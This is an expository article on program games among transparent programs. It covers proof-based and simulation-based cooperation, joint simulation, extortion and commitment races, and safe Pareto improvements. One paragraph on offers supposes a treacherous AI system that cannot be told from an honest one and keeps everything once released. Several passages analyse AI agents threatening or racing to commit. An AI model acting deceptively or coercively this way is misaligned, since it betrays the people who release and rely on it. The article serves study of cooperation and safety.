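The same problem affects PrudentBot when its proofs have a limited length. To cooperate with its copy, PrudentBot must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy defects because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. Proving this within k characters requires a short proof that no contradiction has a proof of up to about k characters. PA can prove that no such contradiction exists for any given k by checking every possibility, but that proof is enormous. The shortest proof has at least k^ε characters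 for some ε above 0, but logicians don't know whether about k characters are enough.

With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues' limited version uses the same proof system and the same length limit for both conditions. Two of these PrudentBots cooperate if a short enough proof exists and defect otherwise, but nobody yet knows whether such a proof exists.

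### Opponents that are hard to analyse

Barasz and colleagues call their set-up artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and they warn that the computations could be intractably long. They do not claim that rational agents will cooperate in practice.

The length of the search is the easier problem, because the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order is hopeless, since an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. But Critch and colleagues point out that if both DUPOCs begin with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. The harder problem is finding a proof that works when different people have written the two programs in different ways.

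A more serious objection is that many important programs are now large neural networks, and we can prove little about what they will do. A DUPOC facing such a network would find no proof and defect, even if the network was going to cooperate. Critch and colleagues see a benefit here, because DUPOC rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, which gives programmers a reason to write programs that others can analyse. But this only helps if they can make their programs easy to analyse without losing what makes them useful, which is hard to do with neural networks.

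One way round the objection is to have a short conventional program check proofs and choose the action, while the network only suggests proofs to check. An opponent would then have to analyse only the short program, provided the owners supplied the right proof with the code. Otherwise, it would also need to establish that the network will suggest that proof.

This works if cooperating is a single action that the short program can take, such as releasing a payment. But if cooperating means doing months of honest work on a joint project, the network would be doing that work, and an opponent would need a proof about everything the network might do in that time. Putting a simple program around the network doesn't make that proof any easier to find.

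Another response is to require less than certainty. In a probabilistic version of DUPOC, the program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Critch and colleagues prove that for large k, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 80 per cent when q is 0.9. But each program still needs a proof about its opponent, even if it only proves a probability.

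Critch and colleagues also suggest that the results might extend to systems that form beliefs by machine learning instead of formal proof. Such a system would need to represent programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They argue that any highly general reasoner could have these abilities, but they don't prove a version of Löb's theorem for learned beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues hope that *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside neural networks, will help such systems reason about one another. So far, its findings are evidence about what a network tends to do, but FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on a proof.

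Running a network on the same input is a much simpler way to find out what it will do in a single decision. The record of the run counts as a proof, though a very long one. This method becomes a problem when the network's decision depends on running its opponent in turn.

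## Can programs cooperate by running each other?

A program could treat its opponent as the opponent treats it by running the opponent's code and copying the result. Two programs that both do this never finish, because each run starts another. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that breaks the chain at random:

*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run my opponent against me and copy its action.*

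Here ε (epsilon) is a small probability, such as 5 per cent. Oesterheld calls the program the ε-grounded FairBot.

When two of these programs meet, the first will probably run the second, that copy of the second will probably run the first, and so on. But each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without running anything. The probability that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last copy cooperates, and so does each program before it in the chain, so both players cooperate and get 3.

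The average number of simulations in the chain is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 when ε is 5 per cent and 99 when it is 1 per cent. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan calls this a little wasteful, because almost every run only passes the same answer along. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random instead of running each simulation.

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with its unconditional cooperation serving as the first move. Oesterheld generalized this into a method for building programs for two-player games from any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and responds as the strategy would. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent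 can exploit it. Just as tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round, the ε-grounded FairBot loses to DefectBot only when it cooperates without first running its opponent, so its average payoff is 1 − ε instead of 1.

Accepting this small loss lets the ε-grounded FairBot play against a large neural network, since running a program doesn't require proving anything about it. It also punishes defection in proportion, defecting slightly less than 5 per cent of the time against an opponent that defects 5 per cent of the time.

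### How small ε has to be

A larger ε shortens the chain, but the program then cooperates more often without checking. DefectBot gets 5 when the program skips the check and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most ½, this is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

That limit is too generous, because an opponent can defect only some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability q. The FairBot runs a fresh copy of the opponent, with new random draws, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)q whatever the opponent really does this time. The opponent's expected payoff works out as

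3 + q[3ε − 1 − (1 − ε)q].

When q is small, the last term hardly matters, so the opponent gains by defecting if ε is above 1/3. If ε is 1/3 or less, the bracket is never positive, so no rate of defection increases the opponent's payoff. This holds for every opponent that finishes running, because its payoff depends only on how often it defects.

| ε | Opponent always defects | Opponent defects 10% of the time |
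|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 3.01 |
| 0.6 | 3.40 | 3.08 |

Occasional defection is harder to deter than constant defection because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. An opponent that always defects provokes a lot of defection, so it often gains only 1, while one that rarely defects gains 2 almost every time it does.

In Chicken, a program that swerves with probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent does not fully deter the opponent from driving straight. An opponent that drives straight with a small probability q gains 1 each time it does so. It loses 1 when the program copies it and drives straight, which happens slightly less often, with probability (1 − ε)q. The net gain is tiny, at most about 0.0014 when ε is 10 per cent, but it disappears only if ε is zero, and then two such programs would simulate each other forever.

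### Why a third player causes trouble

If three ε-grounded FairBots each ran both of the others, every run would start two more with probability 1 − ε. Let h be the probability that a program finishes. It finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The correct value of h is the smaller of the two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 5 per cent, a program finishes only about 5.3 per cent of the time. The programs are sure to finish only if ε is at least ½.

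A program could run just one of the others, chosen at random, and copy its action. Cooper and colleagues show that this is enough for cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2. Copying is an equilibrium in this game for ε up to 1/3. Defecting hurts all the other players, so a program doesn't need to know who defected first.

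In another of their games, it does need to know. Ben and Cara can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Anna can leave them alone, or take 3 from one and give it to the other. Ben gains 5 by defecting. He loses 3 if Cara defects in response and another 3 if Anna fines him, so only both losses together deter him.

Suppose Anna's program runs only Ben's and finds that it defects. Ben's program may have started the defection, or it may have run Cara's program and responded to a defection by hers. If Cara's program started it, fining Ben rewards Cara with 3.

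### Sharing random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program first determine how many rounds of simulation it will look at. All the programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then follows these steps:

1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, make the opening move of some strategy for the repeated game.
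3. Otherwise, run all the programs, including this one, on the list without its first T numbers. Then run them on the list without its first T − 1 numbers, and so on until only the first number is missing.
4. Treat the results as T rounds of a repeated game, and make the strategy's next move.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3. On the list that starts at 0.04, T is 0, so every program acts immediately, which gives round 1. The list that starts at 0.81 gives round 2, in which the programs respond to round 1, and the list that starts at 0.35 gives round 3. The real programs then play round 4.

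Each program runs the others only with a smaller T than its own, so the process has to end. A random list without its first few numbers looks like any other random list, so a program can't use the list to determine whether it is being run for real or simulated. Because every program has access to the whole history, Anna's program can fine whichever player defected first.

Following the steps literally repeats a huge amount of work. With three programs and a T of 10, each real program would start more than a million runs, only 30 of them different. The average running time is finite if the programs store and reuse each result, but infinite for small ε if they don't.

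Programs may also have private random numbers, which could make a program's real action differ from its simulated one. So when a simulated program uses them, the simulation returns a mark instead of the program's action, and the other players' strategies can punish this as they would a defection.

Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs earn on average what their strategies would earn per round in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, so the folk theorem for repeated games applies. For any number of players, an equilibrium exists for each payoff combination that a shared lottery can produce and that gives every player more than her minimax value, if ε is small enough. This covers the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem except those that give a player exactly her minimax value, and the programs don't have to be identical.

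The players might be able to create the shared list themselves. Each puts a random seed in her program, and the programs combine the seeds and generate the list from the result. If the others choose their seeds uniformly at random, no player can influence the combined seed by choosing hers carefully. But a finite seed sets a maximum for T, and a program could safely defect if it detected that it was at the maximum, because that would mean it was real. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds this would happen too rarely, and take too much computation to work out, to be worth exploiting.

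### Separate random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program can follow the same steps with its own list. The programs still finish, but each one computes what the others would do with its list, not what they will do with their own. Two programs may therefore reach different conclusions about whether a third has defected.

This is a serious problem when it takes two players acting together to punish a defector, as in Cooper and colleagues' story of three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. Any pirate can instead defect and take 14, which leaves nothing for those who cooperate. If more than one defects, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce an equal split that leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

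Suppose pirate 1's program looks for the first number below ε and defects whenever the number just after it is less than ¾. The other programs remove numbers only from earlier in their lists, so this next number is the same in all the simulations that one program runs. Each of the other two pirates therefore finds pirate 1 defecting either in every round or in none. The probability that a pirate finds her defecting is ¾, independently of what the other pirate finds and of what she really does.

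If the other two respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and she expects 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she expects about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 she would get by cooperating, so these programs need a shared list to sustain cooperation among the pirates. With one, the other two always hire their lawyers together.

Some games don't require this kind of teamwork. In the game with Anna, Ben and Cara, each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Ben's average loss is therefore the same whether or not Anna's fine and Cara's defection happen together. Ben gains 5 from each defection and loses 6(1 − ε) on average, so he has no reason to defect if ε is below 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games with payoffs of this kind, though only for outcomes in which the players randomise independently.

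In other games, simulation can fail to secure cooperation even with two players. Suppose a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it to a receiver, in which case it doubles to $6. The receiver can then return $4 or keep everything. If his program keeps everything with a small probability q, he gains an extra $4 each time it does. A sender who runs the program once beforehand, and refuses to send if it keeps everything in that run, deprives him of the $2 he would have kept by cooperating. This happens about as often as he gains the extra $4, so he does better by sometimes keeping everything.

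Running the receiver's program twice solves this problem. If the sender sends the money only when both runs return $4, the receiver expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than the $2 he gets by always being fair. The sender can run the program twice because the receiver can submit one that always returns the money and never runs the sender's. When the programs run each other, independent repeats can bring back the explosion that prevents three FairBots from finishing.

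### What simulation cannot reach

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no program can get the pirates to cooperate if it uses the other programs' code only by running it. They also restrict which programs it may run the others against, because it could otherwise run an opponent against a program that compares texts, and the result would reveal how the opponent's code was written. The proof excludes programs that punish a defector by never finishing.

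The idea is to give each program a *depth*, the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts. This depends on its random numbers. A program runs others only at depths below its own, so if a pirate behaves normally below depth t and defects from depth t onwards, the others can notice only at depth t + 1 or more. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least ¾, and suppose she defects from there on.
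2. The others can't deter her by defecting, because she would still get 14 at least ¾ of the time, an average of at least 10.5. They have to hire lawyers.
3. She gains 4 whenever she defects and pirate 2 has no lawyer, and loses 1 whenever both of the others have one. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 2 has to hire one at least ¾ of the time. He must therefore reach depth t + 1 with probability at least ¾.
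4. Now suppose pirate 2 defects from depth t + 1 on. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least ¾.
5. This contradicts the choice of t.

Each of the two pirates would have to look further than the other, which is impossible. A shared list avoids this contradiction by giving all the programs the same depth. A pirate who defects from depth t onward then goes unnoticed only when the depth is exactly t, which is rare if ε is small.

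Tennenholtz's programs do get the pirates to cooperate without shared random numbers, because they compare texts. So simulation without shared random numbers can't reach every outcome in his theorem. We still don't know exactly which outcomes it can reach.

### Watching a simulation together

The players could all watch the same simulation instead of each running the others. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a *joint simulation*, in which a device runs copies of two AI agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to the real agents before they act. All the agents, including the simulated ones, care only about the payoffs in the real game.

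A single joint simulation does not get the agents to cooperate. An agent that has just watched the simulation knows that it is itself real and that its choice can't affect what the other does, so it defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate for the sake of their real counterparts. This is like a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

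To change this, Kovařík and colleagues give the simulated agents the same device, so that they too can watch a simulation before acting. The device refuses to run a simulation with some small probability r, which prevents an endless chain. With two levels of simulation, the agents act in this order:

| Agents | What they see before acting | Round |
|---|---|---|
| In the inner simulation | Nothing | 1 |
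| In the outer simulation | Round 1 | 2 |
| In reality | Rounds 1 and 2 | 3 |

The chain of simulations is a repeated game in which only the last round counts. The real agents play that round, but no agent knows while playing whether its round is the last.

The agents have the same incentives as they would if the earlier rounds counted. Round k takes place with probability (1 − r)^(k − 1) and is the last round with probability r(1 − r)^(k − 1), so each round has the same relative weight as in an ordinary repeated game that ends after each round with probability r. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any set of strategies brings the same expected payoffs in both games, once they scale the repeated game's total by r.

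The strategy *grim trigger* sustains cooperation by cooperating until any round shows a defection and then defecting forever. Suppose an agent has seen only cooperation and is considering defecting. With probability r it is real and gets 5. Otherwise it is in a simulation, every agent watching the simulation then defects, and its real counterpart gets 1. Defecting therefore yields 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r on average, while cooperating yields 3, so defecting is no better than cooperating if r is at most ½.

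The limit for two ε-grounded FairBots was 1/3 because each responded to a separate run of the other, so an agent that defected occasionally nearly always did so against a cooperator. Defecting at random gives no such advantage under joint simulation, because both agents see the same record. Each defection is the same gamble between payoffs of 5 and 1.

The folk theorem for repeated games also holds here, for any number of players, if r is small enough. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and some other equilibria are unfair to one of the players. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with a shared list as roughly a way to get joint simulation without a central device.

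Cooperation here requires uncertainty about when the simulations end. If everyone knows that the device runs at most ten nested simulations, agents that have watched ten know they are real, so they defect. Agents that have watched nine then have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies all the way down to agents that have watched none. In some other games, though, agents can still reach better outcomes with a known limit.

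An agent that may be in a simulation has a causal reason to cooperate, because if it is, the real agents will see what it does. Cooperation in this setting therefore doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. Lewis's prisoners, by contrast, could cooperate only by treating their own choices as evidence about a replica's.

### Am I in a simulation?

The case for cooperating depends on how likely an agent thinks it is to be real rather than simulated. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. In their best-known example, Sleeping Beauty, researchers toss a coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Some philosophers say she should assign heads a probability of ½ when she wakes, and others say ⅓.

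Joint simulation avoids this problem, even though many copies of an agent may exist and none remembers being the others. By the time an agent has to act, it knows how many nested simulations it has watched. Only one copy of it ever acts after watching exactly three, for example, so it doesn't have to divide its belief among copies that have seen the same thing.

Kovařík and colleagues show that the leading theories then agree. An agent should believe with probability r that it is real, and with probability r(1 − r)ⁿ that it is n levels inside a simulation, however many simulations it has watched. If the device refuses 1 per cent of the time (r = 0.01), an agent about to act should be 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. A player in an ordinary repeated game that ends with probability r after each round should hold the same beliefs about how many rounds remain.

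One theory implies otherwise, because it gives more weight to possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times. But it also has odd results in ordinary games. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, a player in the first round must, under this theory, believe that a second round has only a ⅓ chance.

All of this assumes that an agent has no other way to tell a simulation from reality, which is harder to ensure as its surroundings become more complicated.

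### When a simulator meets a prover

Proof-based and ε-grounded FairBots each cooperate with their own kind. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that they also cooperate with each other, although the first searches for proofs and the second runs its opponent.

Let S be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based one. The argument again uses Löb's theorem:

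1. If S is provable, the proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, S is true, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies it.
3. So it is provable that if S is provable, then S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so both programs cooperate.

Playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself. This makes cooperation even easier for a program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", because the statement follows directly from the FairBot's rule and the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

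PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance. Oesterheld therefore relaxes this condition, so that PrudentBot must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. If ε is 5 per cent and θ is 99 per cent, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.2 on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.95.

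With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. Oesterheld proves this for ε up to 2/3, for payoffs where a lone defector gets 4. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, ε has to be at most 1/3 when one of the programs is ε-grounded. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the four.

People who choose different methods can therefore write programs that cooperate, as long as the programs respond to behaviour. But unlike PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. In the interview, Oesterheld says this is difficult to fix, but he isn't sure it is a fault. The person who submitted CooperateBot might have chosen it at random from a ladder of programs, where each program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the one below it. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the program above CooperateBot.

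Filan objects that most things, such as his water bottle, aren't agents, and a program that treats them all as possible tests will make a lot of bad decisions. Oesterheld accepts that a program has to form beliefs about whether anyone is simulating what it does to the water bottle and will respond to the result.

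## Can transparent players extort each other?

Programs can enforce unfair bargains just as well as fair ones. Under the folk theorems for program games and for joint simulation, every feasible pair of payoffs above the minimax values can be an equilibrium outcome, however lopsided.

Kovařík and colleagues mention a mild form of extortion under joint simulation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Alice's agent defects whenever the number of nested simulations the agents have watched is divisible by ten. Bob's agent has to cooperate even in those cases, because if it ever defects, Alice's agent defects at every level from which it can see the defection.

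If the device returns no simulation 1 per cent of the time, the number of simulations the real agents have watched is a multiple of ten (counting zero) with probability 0.01/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5 per cent. When it is, Bob gets 0 and Alice gets 5. Otherwise both get 3, so Bob averages 2.69 and Alice 3.21.

Bob's agent does best to accept this. If it defected at a level where Alice's agent also defects, it would get 1 if it is real and lead to a payoff of 1 if it isn't. Defecting at any other level would yield 1.04 on average. Alice could therefore demand much more. If her agent defected at just under two-thirds of the levels, Bob would still get slightly more than 1 and she would get almost 4.33, which is also the most she could get with Tennenholtz's programs.

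### A threat that nobody carries out

Now give each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma a third action, destroy, which leaves both players with −100 whatever the other does:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| **Destroy** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

Bob's minimax value falls from 1 to −100, because he has no defence if Alice destroys. She can then submit this program:

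*If my opponent is CooperateBot, defect. Otherwise, destroy.*

Bob gets 0 by submitting CooperateBot and −100 by submitting anything else, so he submits CooperateBot. Alice gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, so neither gains by deviating. Nobody uses the new action in this equilibrium, but its availability raises the most Alice can extract from 4.33 to 5 and pushes Bob below the 1 he could previously guarantee himself. Even if Alice would lose a million by destroying, she would still get 5 as long as Bob gives in.

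Some of the new equilibria are terrible for both players. Under joint simulation, the agents could destroy at nine levels in ten and cooperate at the tenth, for an average of about −90 each. They would respond to any departure by destroying at every later level. Mutual destruction is even a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because a player whose opponent destroys gets −100 whatever she does. It isn't trembling-hand perfect, since destroying is the worse choice if there is any chance the opponent will do something else.

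Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, warn that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. Here they are the same ability, because Alice's program reads its opponent's code and makes its action depend on what it finds, exactly as CliqueBot does.

### The case for never giving in

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of a threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

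If Bob thinks Alice will press it with probability p, refusing costs him 10,000p dollars on average, so paying the $1,000 looks better to him if p is above 10 per cent. If Alice has bound herself to carry out the threat and Bob pays with probability g, she expects to gain 1,000g − 500(1 − g) dollars, which is positive only if g is above 1/3. She loses $500 if she threatens someone who never pays.

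The argument for refusing all threats is that if Alice simulates Bob perfectly and finds that he never pays, she has no reason to threaten him. Bob then loses nothing by his policy, because he never has to act on it. He could also pay with a probability just under 1/3, much as the simulator in the demand game sometimes gives way. This would deter Alice equally well, and he would lose less if someone threatened him anyway.

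Bob can make threats less attractive by preparing a threat of his own. In the same example, he might have a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in retaliation, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and she profits only if he pays more than about 71 per cent of the time. But if she goes ahead anyway, he loses another $1,000.

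### Who has to adapt to whom

The argument for refusing assumes that Bob's policy is fixed and that Alice adapts to it. One can just as easily assume the opposite.

A standard example in discussions of blackmail concerns a baron and a countess who have had an affair. Exposure would cost each of them 100, and the countess can pay the baron 10 to keep quiet. He chooses a rule, and she responds to it:

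| Baron's rule | Her best response | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reveal | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last rule, and the countess pays. But if she adopts a rule of never paying and he has to take it as given, the same blackmail would give him −100, so he doesn't blackmail her. The player whose rule the other takes as given is in effect a Stackelberg leader, and they can't both be the leader. Adding a third player doesn't change this. The countess's brother could protect her by threatening to shoot the baron if he blackmails her, but only if the baron has to take that threat as given.

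*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents with visible source code who can simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious solution. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or the target might foresee a binding threat and give in. It is also unclear whether better prediction on both sides helps the threatener or the target.

There are some reasons to expect that agents will refuse to give in to extortion. Giving in to one threat invites more. Extortion also destroys value on average, so agents who don't know whether they will be extorting or extorted have a reason to support measures against it. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that these measures are a public good, so each agent is tempted to let the others provide them.

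### Opponents who threaten regardless

Refusing can't deter someone who makes threats whether or not they work. Suppose a fraction f of the people Bob meets threaten him whatever his policy and press the button if he refuses, while the rest threaten him only if it pays. If he always gives in, everyone threatens him and he loses $1,000 each time. If he always refuses, his average loss is $10,000f, which is smaller only if f is below 10 per cent. Paying just under a third of the time raises this limit to about 14 per cent. In the demand game, the two limits were 80 and 90 per cent. Refusal is much harder to justify here because Bob loses ten times what he would have paid if the threat is carried out.

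Defenders of refusal reply that it still influences anyone who threatens because the threat might work. It fails to influence only those who would make and carry out the threat even if they knew it would fail. But Bob may be unable to tell which kind of opponent he has, just as the simulator in the demand game can't tell why a program always writes 9.

### Threats and offers

A player who refuses all threats also has to know which proposals are threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure. In both, one side pays to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. To tell them apart, the player has to compare the proposal with a default, such as what each side would have done if it had simply pursued its own interests. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to make the other side worse off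 than the default unless it pays. By this test, a lender who says he will repossess a house if the mortgage isn't paid is not making a threat, because repossessing it would be in his interest anyway.

In the earlier examples, whether a proposal counts as extortion can depend on the default. Alice's demand to defect at every tenth level leaves Bob with 2.69. That is an offer if the default is mutual defection, where he would get 1, but extortion if the default is mutual cooperation, where he would get 3. Two programs that both refuse extortion but use different defaults could therefore refuse each other's proposals and end up with 1 each. The threat to destroy is less ambiguous because it is worse for Bob than either default.

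Offers depend on prediction in much the same way as refusals do. Refusing deters only a threatener who can predict the refusal, and an offer gives the other side a reason to be honest only if the person making it can tell whether the other side will keep its word. Suppose someone can release a powerful AI system in return for a promise of half of what it produces. If she can't read its code well enough to tell an honest system from a treacherous one and releases it on a guess, her decision doesn't depend on what the system will do. A treacherous system is then released just as often as an honest one and keeps everything, so her offer gives the system no reason to be honest.

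### Commitment races

If agents adapt to the commitments they learn about, each has a reason to commit before the others do. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead to disaster. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's earlier malice. Such agents give in to credible threats, and make threats when others are likely to give in. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, even before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

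Whether a commitment is "early" here depends more on what the agent knows than on when it commits. An agent that keeps thinking about its opponent may discover that the opponent has already committed, and will then adapt to that commitment. An agent that commits without looking avoids this, just as a driver in Chicken can gain by refusing to look.

Two agents may also each commit without knowing that the other has. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but it takes time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before they find out.

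Suppose the resource is worth 10 and the two systems split it evenly if neither commits. A system that commits alone gets 6 and leaves the other with 4, and if both commit they fight and get nothing. If the other system commits with probability p, committing yields 6(1 − p) and waiting yields 4p + 5(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.2. In the mixed equilibrium, each system commits with that probability, so they fight 4 per cent of the time, and each expects 4.8 instead of the 5 it would get if neither committed. This is another game of Chicken, played over commitments instead of actions. Reading each other's code doesn't help if the systems commit before they read it.

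One proposed answer is to accept unfair demands only some of the time, as in the demand game, regardless of when the other side committed to them. Committing early to an unfair demand then brings slightly less than asking for a fair share, so players gain nothing by rushing to commit first. But a would-be extortionist can also adopt a policy that ignores what the other side does, and it is not obvious why others should adapt to the refuser's policy rather than the extortionist's. The proposal works in particular games, though even its supporters regard the general theory as an open problem.

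Others suggest a waiting period in which agents can see each other's commitments and withdraw their own before they become binding. That might start a new race over the final decision to confirm or withdraw. A more hopeful suggestion is that agents may have less reason to race if many agents in the population have habits or norms that make them resist exploitation, because an aggressive commitment would then mostly lead to fights.

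### Making failure less costly

Agents can also try to reduce the damage when bargaining fails, without first agreeing on what is fair. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how a game is played so that every player does at least as well as they would have in the original game, however it would have been played.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or not, and can raise an army or send only the country's leader. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore better for a country whatever the other does. The remaining payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are:

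| | Both demand | Only Aliceland demands | Only Bobbesia demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both raise armies** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Both send only leaders** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Armies and leaders differ only in that armies fight a war if both sides demand the desert. The countries could tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but bargain as if a clash between the leaders were worth −3 to each. The representatives then face the same decision as before. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, and all other outcomes stay the same.

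The pretence is necessary. If the representatives used the true payoffs for the game without armies, demanding would always be better, so both would demand and each would get 1. A country that would have got 2 with armies would then be worse off.

If the representatives played the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time. War would break out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries can know that the new instructions are an improvement without knowing how likely war was. They need to assume only that the representatives never choose an action that is always worse than another, that removing such actions doesn't affect their other choices, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption could fail if, for example, the names of the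 actions influence the representatives.

Each country also has to make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise, either could gain by secretly keeping its army. A program could follow the new instructions if the other country's program does too, and otherwise raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement is the outcome of some program equilibrium, as long as each player would have got at least their minimax value without the improvement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on promises others can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise to disarm.

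The same idea can make extortion less harmful. DiGiovanni describes *surrogate goals*, in which an agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor values slightly more than the original. Bob might appoint a representative that minds losing a worthless token slightly more than losing his $10,000. Alice then does better by threatening the token, and the representative pays her about as often as Bob would have. If the representative refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob keeps his $10,000. Bob still gets extorted, but he loses less when threats fail.

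### Getting players to accept the improvement

The players also need a reason to accept such an arrangement, and more than one arrangement may be available. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how programs can renegotiate. In the paper's example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. The second slot reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0.

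If each expects the other to give way, the first insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, so they don't meet. A renegotiating program prevents this as follows:

1. Check whether the opponent also renegotiates. If not, play the default program.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the defaults.

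Here both programs could propose slot 3 whenever their defaults choose different slots. Each person then gets 1 instead of 0, and neither loses the chance that the other will give way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if players maximise their expected payoffs and believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, they always have a renegotiating program they like at least as much as their default. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least the lowest payoff they could get in any *efficient* outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. This minimum is 1 each in the meeting example and 2 each with the payoffs used here for Chicken. A player therefore does no worse than by giving in completely, but the result can't guarantee more than this, and it doesn't determine who gets the better slot.

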